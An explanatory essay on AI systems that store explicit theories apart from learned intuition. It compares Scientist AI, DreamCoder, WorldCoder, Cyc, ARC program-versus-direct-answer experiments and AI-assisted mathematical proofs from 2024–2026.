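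Any machine that can write can produce separate statements without a special module for them, and a theory in an ordinary text file is as open to criticism as one in a purpose-built module. But a network can write down an excellent theory and then answer the next question from intuition, without using the theory. Engineers who build a separate module for theories can also make the rest of the machine consult it, and can require that a failed prediction lead to a change in some particular statement. Whether these requirements are worth imposing is an engineering question that Popper's philosophy can't answer.

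## How would a machine with separate explanatory and intuitive knowledge work?

Most designs for such a machine use the same loop. A trained network proposes a theory in a formal language, such as algebra or program code. A checker, which is usually ordinary software, works out what the theory implies. The machine compares these implications with observations and rejects the theories that fail. It stores the rest and trains the network on them to improve its next proposals. The network's weights hold the intuitive knowledge, and the stored theories are the explanatory knowledge. In mathematics, a proof checker can take the place of observation, as it does in AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover.

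### Dropping a ball

Suppose the machine has two measurements of a ball dropped from a tower: it has fallen 5 metres after one second and 20 metres after two. The network proposes d = 15t − 10 and d = 5t². The checker calculates that both formulas give 5 at t = 1 and 20 at t = 2, so the machine keeps both. At t = 3, the first gives 35 metres and the second 45, so the machine requests that measurement, gets 45, and deletes the first formula. Training then makes the network slightly more likely to propose a formula with t² when it next receives distances that grow like these.

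The checker could have rejected d = 15t − 10 without a third measurement, because at t = 0 the formula puts the ball 10 metres above the hand that released it. But the machine can only detect this error if it has also stored the statement that a dropped ball starts where it was released.

Many other formulas fit the three measurements too. For example, d = 5t² + k(t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) fits them for any value of k, because the added term is zero each time. With k = 1, it predicts 86 metres after four seconds instead of 80. Measuring the distance at four seconds would rule that formula out, but multiplying the added term by (t − 4) gives one that fits all four measurements. As with the swans of Raleigh, the data can't narrow the formulas down to one, so the machine also needs a preference for simple theories.

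Like the physics student, the machine can interpret the 5 in d = 5t² as half the strength of gravity, so that d = gt²/2 with g rounded to 10. It can then predict the result of a drop that nobody has tried. Where gravity is one sixth as strong, the ball will fall 45/6 = 7.5 metres in three seconds. The three measurements don't favour this interpretation over one in which the 5 is the same everywhere, because both give the same distance for every drop from the tower. The network has to propose the gravity interpretation, and only a drop under different gravity can test it.

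A machine that only stored facts outside the network, much as many AI products already look things up in documents before answering, would be much less capable. A table of the three measurements would be easy to inspect and correct, and it would immediately give 45 metres for three seconds, but it wouldn't contain the distance for four seconds or for the Moon. A document containing the formula would help only if something applied it. In the loop, software derives the theory's consequences, and a failed prediction changes what is in the store. With Cyc, a vast collection of common-sense statements, people did most of the writing and correcting.

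### Scientist AI gives theories weights

Real measurements contain errors, so deleting a theory after one bad prediction is risky. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a more forgiving design called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Its world model is a network that generates theories, made of statements linked by cause and effect, in ordinary or formal language. A second network, the inference machine, answers questions. Each theory gets a weight from Bayes' rule:

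P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory).

The first factor on the right is the probability of the data if the theory is true. The second is the theory's probability before the data are considered, which falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write the theory down. In the standard version, it halves with every extra bit.

For the two formulas for the ball, suppose that the measuring instrument's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 metres, and that the formal language expresses d = 15t − 10 in three fewer bits than d = 5t². The straight line then starts out 2³ = 8 times as probable as the curve. The first two measurements don't change the ratio. A reading of 45 metres at three seconds matches the curve's prediction exactly and is two standard deviations from the line's, so it is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable under the curve. The curve's probability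 is now 7.4/(7.4 + 8), or 48 per cent. A second reading of 45 metres at three seconds raises it to 87 per cent.

If someone asks whether the ball will have fallen more than 65 metres after four seconds, the machine averages the theories' answers by weight. The curve implies 80 metres and the line 50, so the machine answers "yes, with probability 0.87". After only one reading at three seconds, the probability would have been 0.48. Averaging is central to the proposal because ordinary training can settle on one of several equally good explanations and produce overconfident answers. If two theories explain the data equally well and only one implies that an action is dangerous, Bengio and his colleagues want the answer to reflect that danger.

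With more than a few theories, nobody can list them all and add up their weights. The proposal relies instead on methods such as generative flow networks, which learn to produce objects with frequencies proportional to a given score. Here the score is the product on the right of Bayes' rule, which can be computed for one theory without knowing the total for all the others. The inference machine can then train on synthetic data, meaning imaginary cases generated from the theories.

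*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* uses the board game Go to explain why separating the two kinds of knowledge might save data. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large network. AlphaGo became superhuman by training on games that a computer generated from the rules. The equations of physics are also short, but using them to predict how molecules will behave can take enormous computation. A machine would need only enough real data to identify the short theory, and could generate the rest of its training data from that theory.

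The analogy with Go makes the proposal look somewhat stronger than it is, because people supplied the rules of Go and those rules are exactly right. The paper concedes that this approach has generally done less well when a machine had to learn its world model, and that training on simulations can amplify rare errors in the model. For example, a network trained on a million imaginary falls generated from d = 15t − 10 would learn to reproduce that formula's wrong answers.

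LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025, has since revised the design. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true, and an Explainer, which proposes other statements that might bear on it. The Predictor can answer directly, or it can average its answers for the cases where the Explainer's statements are true or false, weighted by the probability of each case. They compare these two methods to Kahneman's fast and slow systems. Suppose someone asks whether a newspaper report is true, and the Explainer proposes "the reporter is careful". The Predictor gives that statement a probability of 0.7. It gives the report a probability of 0.9 if the reporter is careful and 0.4 if not, so the average is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. A direct answer of 0.6 would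 be inconsistent with this, and training is meant to remove such inconsistencies.

The revised design also separates observations from claims. A sentence from the Flat Earth Society enters the training data as a record that the society made the claim. The claim itself becomes a separate statement, and the Predictor has to estimate the probability that it is true. Bengio and colleagues specify what converting ordinary text into such records must achieve, but they don't give a complete algorithm for it.

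Few tests have been reported. As of 2025, researchers had tried the underlying methods only in narrow domains, on theories short enough for fairly small networks to generate. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing power to train and evaluate the main components at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* reported in November that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

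Models that LawZero didn't build provide some indirect evidence. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven leading language models for probabilities directly and, in separate conversations, for the pieces needed to calculate the same probabilities by averaging over a hidden cause. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from their calculated probabilities by less than two percentage points on average. Several other models were less consistent. In every model, the direct answers were at least twice as far from the truth when this difference was large as when it was small, which makes a large difference a useful warning sign.

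But averaging over explanations didn't reliably improve the answers. When the average differed greatly from the direct answer, it was closer to the truth 64 per cent of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but had larger errors for DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Haiku 5.5. DeepSeek's errors came mainly from misjudging how likely the hidden cause was. Reasoning through an explicit explanation evidently helps only when the judgements in it are good. The case for Scientist AI is also weaker because two models came close to the desired consistency without its special training, at least on small problems.

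### DreamCoder grows a library

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020), an older system, ran the whole loop, though on much smaller problems. Its theories are short programs, and each task consists of a few examples that a program must reproduce. A library of functions holds the explicit knowledge, while the intuitive knowledge is in a recognition network that estimates which functions a task's solution will use. The system repeats three phases.

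1. While "awake", it tries programs in the order that the network considers most probable, runs each on the examples, and keeps up to five solutions per task. When the examples are exact, a single wrong output eliminates a program.
2. In the first "sleep" phase, it rewrites the solutions to expose pieces they have in common and adds the most useful pieces to the library.
3. In the second, it assembles random programs from the library, turns them into imaginary tasks, solves those, and trains the network on the solutions. Half of the training uses these "dreams" and half uses real tasks.

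DreamCoder adds a function to its library when doing so reduces the combined length of the library and all the solutions written with it. If a function takes 20 bits to store and saves 8 bits each time a solution uses it, adding it reduces the total once it has been used three times. In one case, the system had a program that doubled every number in a list and another that subtracted one from every number. It rewrote both to expose the shared operation, "do this to every item", and added that operation to the library.

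The library reduces the search by shortening programs, and the network reduces it by narrowing the options at each step. The number of programs to try is roughly the number of options at each step, raised to the power of the number of steps. A 32-step program with ten options per step is one of 10³² possibilities. If the library shortens it to five steps but grows to offer 30 options at each, there are 30⁵ possibilities, or about 24 million. If the network then narrows the 30 options to five likely ones, only 3,125 remain. DreamCoder achieved a reduction of this kind when it learned to sort a list. It found a program with five function calls in under ten minutes. Written with the starting functions alone, the program needed 32 calls, and brute-force search would have taken more than 10⁷² years.

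Ellis and colleagues tested DreamCoder on 108 text-editing problems from a programming competition, with ten minutes for each. It solved 3.7 per cent before learning and 79.6 per cent after. With as much computing time as the competition allowed, it solved 84.3 per cent, against 82.4 per cent for the best competitor, even though the competition supplied a hand-made set of functions for each problem and DreamCoder used one library it had learned. The researchers also tested versions without the network or without the growing library. On drawing pictures and building towers of blocks, the full system solved nearly every problem, while none of these versions or rival methods solved more than 60 per cent, so this design needed both kinds of knowledge to do well.

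In one test, DreamCoder had to find 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical data for each, starting with arithmetic and some functions for handling lists. It found 93 per cent of them in eight cycles. It first built functions for vectors, then a general inverse-square pattern that it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force.

DreamCoder did only part of what a physicist does. The data for each law fit the equation exactly and contained the quantities that appear in it, so people had already decided what to measure. Newton had to work out that a planet's mass matters and its colour doesn't. DreamCoder's results are formulas, and nothing in its program for gravitation represents a planet or a pull. They are explicit and easy to refute, but they aren't yet explanatory knowledge in the full sense.

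### Language models that write the world model

Language models are trained on a great deal of code and can often write a plausible program in one attempt, which makes much larger theories practical. In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) used one to write a world model as a Python program. One function predicts the next situation from the current one and an action, and another predicts the reward. The agent plays, compares what happens with what the program predicted, and gives any mismatch to the language model, which repairs the program. If the program moves the player one square right whenever the agent presses "right", the first collision with a wall will show that the program needs a condition about walls. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with agents in which the language model itself simulates the world. In WorldCoder, the language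 model writes the simulation, and a planner can then try out moves in it without calling the language model again.

A program can fit everything an agent has seen and still be wrong about what the agent hasn't tried, such as whether a door opens. WorldCoder therefore also requires the program to be optimistic, meaning that a planner using it must be able to find a route to a reward. If the only possible route is through the door, the program has to allow the door to open. The agent then tries the door and either gets through or obtains a counterexample to the program. On grid-based games and planning tasks, WorldCoder needed less experience than deep reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and reward, and less computation than agents that consult a language model at every step.

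Finding a single large program that describes everything becomes very hard as the world gets more complicated. *PoE-World* (2025) instead uses many small programs, each covering one regularity, and multiplies their predictions together. Suppose one program gives a probability of 0.8 that the player will move right when someone presses "right" and 0.2 that the player will stay put. Another program, about walls, gives 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.08 and 0.18, which become 0.31 and 0.69 when rescaled to add up to 1, so the combined prediction is that the player will probably stay put. From a brief demonstration, this method produced world models good enough to plan with in Atari video games, including the notoriously hard Montezuma's Revenge.

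*Twin* (2026) describes a successor that plays unfamiliar games without being told the controls or the goal. The agent may not act until its program reproduces every change it has observed so far. It is optimistic only when it plans and looks for goals, so the hope of a reward can't distort the program. Requiring the program to match every observation suits games with fixed rules. In a game with dice, a program without probabilities couldn't be sure of passing this test, and PoE-World's multiplied probabilities would be the better tool.

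Other systems use code differently. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), Lehrach and colleagues (2025) had a language model translate a game's written rules into a program that a search algorithm could use for planning. The theory therefore came from people, and the model only formalised it. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent maintains the program that governs an imaginary world, and a trained video model draws the result.

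### Who supplies the vocabulary?

A machine that writes theories needs some starting concepts to write them in. For DreamCoder, people supplied these as a set of functions. In one test, it began with little more than recursion, which lets a function call itself, and some list operations from 1959. It rebuilt much of the standard set of functions used in functional programming, but it took about five days on 64 processors to solve 20 introductory programming exercises. Ellis and colleagues concluded that starting from so little is unlikely to be the best route to AI, and they favour building in rich concepts and learning the rest.

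The vocabulary also affects which theories count as simple. In a language with a symbol for squaring, d = 5t² is shorter than it would be without one. Mathematicians have proved that switching between general-purpose languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a translation program. Enough data will therefore outweigh the choice of language, but three drops of a ball may not be enough. Scientist AI's designers treat the choice of language as an open question.

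Language models largely avoid the problem because they already have the vocabulary of everyone whose text they trained on. This is a great advantage unless the right concept is one nobody has thought of. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026), which builds executable world models from images, can select only among mechanisms that a language model proposes, and the paper acknowledges that unfamiliar physics might require new mechanisms.

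The December 2025 LessWrong post *an introduction to modular induction* looks for a way for a machine to get its concepts from data alone, by building a world model out of parts people can recognise. Its guiding idea is compression. In the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that change by simple rules, a program can store each recurring pattern once and replace every copy with a pointer. This doesn't work for oak trees, because no two match atom for atom. The post therefore suggests a hierarchy of small functions that can call simpler ones. An "oak leaf" function would produce an average leaf when given no input, and more unusual leaves when given longer inputs. A cap on each function's complexity is supposed to prevent a single giant function from describing the whole world.

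The scheme has a loophole, because one of the functions, or several working together, could be an interpreter that runs any program it receives. The entire description of the world could then go into the interpreter's input, where the cap doesn't apply, and the recognisable parts would disappear. Banning long inputs wouldn't solve this, because some things in the world are complicated and don't break down into simple pieces. The author considers the problem unsolved. It matters for the other designs too, since they also prefer short theories, and it suggests that brevity alone won't give a machine concepts that people recognise. A commenter recommended letting a network learn its own concepts and finding them afterwards, arguing that hand-crafted symbolic AI has been very fragile in a messy world.

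### Turning images into symbols

The example of the falling ball started from "45 metres after 3 seconds", but a camera provides only millions of pixel values. A neural network usually has to find the ball, follow it and convert its position into metres, and its mistakes can look like refutations. If it loses the ball behind a branch and reports 38 metres, a strict checker will delete the correct theory. Bayesian weights reduce this problem, as long as the machine has a reasonable estimate of how often the network is wrong.

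Most of the systems described so far have faced an easier problem. DreamCoder received the position of every block in its tower-building tasks along with the picture. Twin plays on grids, where each square's contents are unambiguous. VisualPatchWorld's four test domains were all simulations, and in one of them it used a small network, calibrated in advance, to estimate objects' positions and orientations. Its paper leaves physical robots and cluttered scenes to future work.

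Scientist AI has a similar difficulty with words. Its statements are in ordinary language, and nothing guarantees that the Predictor will interpret them as people do. Bengio and colleagues expect that it will, because the same words appear in claims, measurements, paraphrases and contradictions from many sources, and an odd interpretation would make most of these harder to explain. This is plausible, since language models learn the ordinary meanings of most words from similar material. But it is still a prediction about the outcome of training, and they list it among their assumptions.

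### Can the machine afford to search?

Language models let a machine try fewer proposals, but each proposal takes more computation. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that repeatedly writing, refining and querying these programs can take a lot of computation. This is easiest to justify when the machine will use the finished program many times.

Checking can be a worse bottleneck. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, points out that computers can check candidate solutions in mathematics and program search at negligible cost, whereas tests in biology are slow, costly and only partly informative. A machine may be practical if it needs ten thousand tries to find a good program, but not if it needs ten thousand clinical trials. Explicit theories help, as they did with the two lamps, by showing which test is worth running.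 For the ball, another measurement at one second would be useless, but one at three seconds would settle the matter.

Even a correct theory may take too much computation to use. Quantum physics describes large molecules very accurately, but calculating their properties from it is often impossible in practice. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a machine with limited computing power would come to rely on the rougher theories of chemistry and biology for such cases. It would then have many theories that overlap and are, strictly speaking, false, and it would need to keep track of where each one works.

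It could also miss the best theory. The paper compares the search to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter, which shows only the height of the spot where one is standing. A theory that the network never generates gets no weight in the average, so the machine could be confident and wrong. The paper proposes including all existing scientific theories among the candidates. This would keep the machine from overlooking known theories, but it could still miss those that nobody has thought of.

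### Does intuition end up doing most of the work?

A language model asked to explain falling balls would probably propose d = gt²/2 immediately, because its training data included the formula in hundreds of textbooks. The loop would then only confirm what was already in the weights. In the systems that write world models as code, intuition clearly contributes most of the knowledge. It matters more which part decides whether a theory survives, and the three designs differ on this.

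| | What proposes theories | What works out their consequences | What changes after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder | A search guided by the recognition network | A program interpreter | The system drops the program; the library and network learn from those that work |
| WorldCoder | A language model | A program interpreter | The language model rewrites the program; its weights stay the same |
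| Scientist AI | A trained network | Largely another trained network | The theories' weights, and the networks through training |

A program interpreter applies a theory exactly as written, even when the network that wrote it would have predicted something else. In Scientist AI, the application of theories is less independent of trained networks. In the 2025 proposal, the inference machine may itself have to estimate how probable each theory makes the data, and in the 2026 version the Predictor estimates the probabilities of the Explainer's statements. LawZero describes this design as a generator held accountable by a neutral estimator. Because the estimator is also a trained network, it can estimate incorrectly what a theory implies, and so reject a good theory or keep a bad one. Calculations and proofs run as ordinary code would be a stronger check, but they often aren't possible for theories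 in ordinary language.

It is also not a defect if intuition proposes most of the ideas, as it does in Einstein's cycle. A written theory becomes useful afterwards, when someone applies it to a case about which nobody has any intuition. The worry is that the machine might do just as well without its explicit part. DreamCoder did much worse when its growing library was removed, so the library was contributing. A system built around a current language model should be compared with the same model given the same observations and computing time but no separate world model.

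## Have machines built that way done better than machines trained as one piece?

Few experiments have compared otherwise identical machines with and without a separate store of theories. Most of the evidence comes from projects that differed in many other ways. The longest-running of these projects built the explicit store and very little else.

### Forty years of writing down common sense

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat set out to write down common sense. His earlier program, the Automated Mathematician, had reportedly rediscovered the prime numbers from 115 starting concepts and about 250 rules of thumb, but then stopped finding anything interesting. Lenat decided that a machine would need an enormous amount of everyday knowledge before it could learn much on its own. His team entered that knowledge into a program called Cyc as statements in formal logic. Lenat (1995) gave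 the examples that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table isn't a table. Encyclopedias leave such facts out because every reader already knows them.

Lenat estimated in 1986 that Cyc would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years. *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) puts the totals at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. That is roughly $7 per assertion, or 60 assertions per person per working day. Lenat expected Cyc to reach a point where it knew enough to learn by reading and to run scientific experiments by itself. He repeatedly predicted that this was close, but it never happened. *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (MIT Technology Review, 2016) reported that Cyc, after 31 years of work, was ready for commercial use. Its known commercial uses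 have been ordinary database and expert-system jobs, of a kind that Oracle and IBM also sell.

Cyc's record is strong evidence against writing a general intelligence's knowledge by hand, but much weaker evidence against keeping theories separate. Cyc had no trained network to propose new statements, because Lenat dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matching, and it had no easy way to find out that a statement was wrong. Little of its knowledge was explanatory. For example, it held the statement that an apple will fall if someone lets go of it. A ten-year-old knows that too, and the statement can't be used to work out how far the apple falls in two seconds or how the fall would differ on the Moon.

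### The bitter lesson

Cyc fits a pattern that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, saw across seventy years of AI research. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that building human knowledge into a program always helps in the short term and pleases the researchers, but progress then levels off. He wrote that the breakthrough eventually comes from a general method that can use far more computation, and he named two such methods, search and learning.

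His examples come from four fields. In 1997 a chess program that relied on deep search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat programs that contained knowledge about words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision once relied on finding edges and simple solid shapes, but researchers have since replaced those methods with deep learning.

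Sutton concluded that building in "how we think we think" always fails eventually. The proposal to keep theories apart from hunches is an idea about how people think, so his conclusion applies to an architecture that builds in that separation, even if the machine has to find all the theories itself.

But his examples are less one-sided than his conclusion. The winning chess program and AlphaGo both contained the rules of their games. Search could work only because people had written down exactly which moves were legal and who had won. The losing approach was to build in human opinions about good play. Vision is similar, since Sutton notes that modern networks keep convolution, a layout that applies the same small pattern detector all over an image. People designed it that way because a cat looks the same wherever it appears in the picture.

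The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week with *A Better Lesson*, which linked Sutton's essay with a fashion among newcomers to AI for adding computing power instead of designing specialised structure. The record supports a compromise in which people design a few general parts and leave the contents to search and learning. Even this compromise may overstate how much people need to design, because DeepMind's MuZero later played Go as well as its predecessor while planning with a learned model of the game instead of rules supplied by people.

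Many readers took *The Bitter Lesson* as an argument for ever larger language models. Sutton rejected this reading in September 2025, in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*. He said that these models learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen, and that they don't change when something unexpected happens. He also thinks they might be another case of the mistake described in *The Bitter Lesson*, because they are trained on vast amounts of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

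The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that a model working on a maths problem often notices that its approach is failing and starts again with another. But Sutton's complaint is about lasting changes, and a model's weights normally stay the same when it does this. His view doesn't support designs with a separate store for theories either. He would replace a machine trained on people's words with one trained on its own experience, and neither has a special place for theories. The strongest systems so far are language models, although developers now train them by trial and error as well as on text.

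### The same network, taught to write a rule or to guess the answer

The closest thing to a controlled experiment uses the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the left grid into the right one in every pair, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. A rule might turn any scatter of blue squares into a single row with the same number of squares.

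Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, trained two copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, on the same puzzles. One copy learned to write a Python program that expresses each puzzle's rule, and the other learned to produce the answer grid directly. People wrote at most 160 of the training programs, and a larger language model mixed and altered these to generate as many as 400,000 new puzzles.

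A computer can test a program before anyone relies on it, by running it on the example pairs and checking whether it reproduces them. A direct answer can't be tested this way, so Li and colleagues combined the two by trying programs first. The combined system used a program's answer if any program fitted all the examples, and otherwise used the direct answer.

| Version | Programs | Direct answers | Combined |
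|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 training puzzles, 400 public test puzzles | 18.8% | 15.3% | 26.5% |
| 400,000 training puzzles and much more computation, same test | 38.0% | 43.0% | 56.75% |
| Cut-down version, private test puzzles | 4% | 18% | 19% |

In the 100,000-puzzle version, writing programs solved about 75 of the 400 test puzzles, answering directly solved about 61, and combining the two methods solved 106. The two methods can therefore have had at most about 30 solved puzzles in common, so each solved at least 30 that the other missed. Chance in training doesn't explain this difference, because when Li and colleagues retrained the networks from different random starting points, networks that used the same method kept solving much the same puzzles.

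They also compared the two methods on a collection of puzzles that each test a single concept. Programs did best at counting and other exact operations. Direct answers did better at judgements such as whether a shape is more horizontal than vertical, which people find easy and programmers find tedious to define. Programs also had an advantage when a puzzle needed several concepts in sequence. This is roughly the difference one would expect between explicit and intuitive knowledge, yet it appeared in two copies of one network trained on the same puzzles.

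The average person solved 60.2 per cent of the test puzzles, and the best person solved 97.8 per cent. The networks did better than people on the fifth of the puzzles that people found hardest, but worse on the fifth that people found easiest. Evidently some rules are short to write in Python but hard for people to spot, while others are easy to spot but take a longer program.

The result depends heavily on computation. The full system sampled 20,000 programs per puzzle. When a cut-down version sampled only a few hundred, writing programs became nearly useless. Direct answering also had a computationally demanding aid, test-time training, in which the computer briefly adjusts the network's weights on the examples from the puzzle being solved. Together with a method of ranking candidate answers, this raised the direct score from about 29 to 43 per cent. Programs remained useful even with these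 aids. A rival team with better test-time training scored 47.1 per cent alone and 61.9 per cent after adding Li and colleagues' networks.

The 2024 competition on these puzzles had similar results. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reported that the best entries using only programs or only direct answers scored around 40 per cent, and that every top entry combined the two. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a general language model trained to reason at length in text, overtook the hybrids with a score of 75.7 per cent, though on a different held-out set of ARC puzzles and at a much higher cost per puzzle. ARC's organisers have since released harder versions.

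Li and colleagues' result shows that stating a rule helps on some problems, but it is weaker evidence for keeping rules in a separate part of a machine. They concluded that joining two specialists isn't enough, since the pair still missed 43 per cent of the puzzles. They thought neither cleverer program search nor more training data was likely to fix this. They would prefer programs whose basic operations are trained networks, so that a line of code could use a learned sense of "mostly horizontal". Such a machine would mix explanatory and intuitive knowledge at every step.

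### Olympiad problems

Mathematics is the best case for a separate explicit part, because software can check a proof perfectly. The International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school pupils, allows a rough comparison of systems with and without such software.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) joined a language model to a program that deduces every fact it can from a diagram. For example, the deduction program can't at first prove that a triangle with equal sides AB and AC also has equal angles at B and C, so the language model proposes a new point D, halfway between B and C. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three pairs of equal sides, so the program deduces that they are congruent and that the angles at B and C are equal. The deduction program solved 14 of 30 olympiad geometry problems alone and 25 with the language model's suggestions.

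AlphaProof (2024), from the same company, works in Lean, a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. A trained network proposes steps, and Lean's core program accepts or rejects each one. At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 out of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. Some solutions took days, whereas contestants get nine hours in all.

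The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued for hybrids of this kind, which he calls neurosymbolic. In *AlphaGeometry2*, he points out that the system's core is a theorem prover of a type people have built since the late 1950s. *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (Marcus, July 2024) also predicted that generative AI, the approach behind ChatGPT, would soon flame out.

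At the 2025 olympiad, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contest's time limit and without Lean. In 2026, AI systems had perfect scores. So at this level, the separate checker gave an early lead, but general models caught up within a year, much as *The Bitter Lesson* would predict.

Marcus replies in his 2025 essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, that the leading models have quietly become hybrids because they now use symbolic tools. He is right that a program interpreter is a part that people designed and understand, and that a model with one can do exact work it would otherwise get wrong. But nobody arranged the model's theories in advance or required it to use them. The model determines when to write a program and what goes into it. This is a much looser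 arrangement than a dedicated store of theories, and the olympiad models succeeded without even an interpreter.

### How machines got the results of 2026

Olympiad problems have known solutions, so the research results of 2026 are a better test of whether a machine needs a formal checker to find something new.

| Result | Who or what searched | Who or what checked the result |
|---|---|---|
| The unit distance conjecture is false (May) | An internal OpenAI model | Nine outside mathematicians |
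| The Jacobian conjecture is false (July) | Levent Alpöge, with Claude Fable 5 | Several independent mathematicians |
| A partial result on the Riemann hypothesis (August) | Claude, using 60 subordinate agents | Two Anthropic mathematicians, and Lean |
| The Riemann hypothesis is true (November) | Levent Alpöge, with Claude | Lean and several other proof checkers |

The unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős made in 1946, is about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Jacobian conjecture was that a map made of polynomials always has an inverse made of polynomials if its Jacobian determinant, a measure of how much it stretches areas or volumes, is a constant other than zero. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has a determinant of 1 everywhere, and its inverse sends (u, v) to (u − v², v). One map that has such a determinant but sends two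 different points to the same place is enough to refute the conjecture, and ordinary algebra can confirm both facts without Lean. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes how Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, worked on the problem with Claude during the football World Cup final on 19 July and then posted the disproof on social media.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. It holds that all the zeros except some well-understood ones have real part 1/2. The August result concerned the share of zeros known to obey it. Scientific American's *No, AI Didn't Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math* reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had subordinate agents vet each approach. The people involved offered little beyond encouragement. According to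 Anthropic, two of its mathematicians then examined the work while Claude and another employee produced a version in Lean. The formal checker therefore came in after the discovery, and during the search one set of trained networks criticised the ideas of another. Popper's cycle of guesses and criticism can evidently run without a formal checker, at least where criticism means looking for a hole in an argument.

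According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the full proof came instead from a search that Alpöge guided from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together, with a crucial late suggestion from Claude. In *No. 035* (2026), a guide to coverage of the proof, Torres contrasts these months of expert guidance with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Alpöge published the proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper.

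It isn't clear how much Lean helped find the main ideas. It must have helped a great deal in working out the details, because nobody could write 17 million correct lines without running the checker along the way. The other results in the table were checked only after they had been discovered.

The final verification was unusually thorough. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four conditions that the proof met within a day:

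1. The formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles.
3. The theorem it proves is that statement and not a subtly different one.
4. Several independent proof checkers accept the proof.

Two of those checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. Software could settle every condition except the one about what mathematicians mean, and experts in number theory and Lean had vetted that statement beforehand.

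A language model working in text can also produce elegant proofs. Putera collected reactions on LessWrong to a proof by GPT-5.4 Pro. Jared Lichtman, an expert on the problem, described the proof as one from "The Book", Erdős's imaginary volume of perfect proofs. When Arb Research tried the problem again, the model found the proof eight times out of ten.

### Can a proof be explicit and still explain nothing?

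Every line of the Riemann proof is explicit, and a checker can identify the exact line where an argument goes wrong. This is supposed to be the main advantage of a separate store of theories. Yet the proof has explained very little to anyone so far. When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it, they looked forward to work that would explain its new ideas. According to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026), Alpöge acknowledged that the library contains unnecessary material and was harder to simplify than he expected. By Deutsch's standard this is a poor explanation, because people could delete parts of it without affecting the conclusion and don't yet know which. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has used three AI systems to help write a provisional 265-page guide, so a readable account may follow.

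In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao ranks three AI-assisted results by how "digested" they are. A proof about the Euler equations, which describe frictionless fluid flow, ranks first. It exists both as a paper that people can read and as Lean code. The Riemann proof ranks last.

A written proof and the Lean proof published with it may contain different arguments. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) recounts that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluids with friction can break down. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which found that the Lean proof accompanying the announcement doesn't correspond to the written one. The software had therefore checked a different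 argument from the one people were reading. A machine with separate explicit and intuitive parts could go wrong in the same way if its network gave users a fluent account that differed from the theory in its store.

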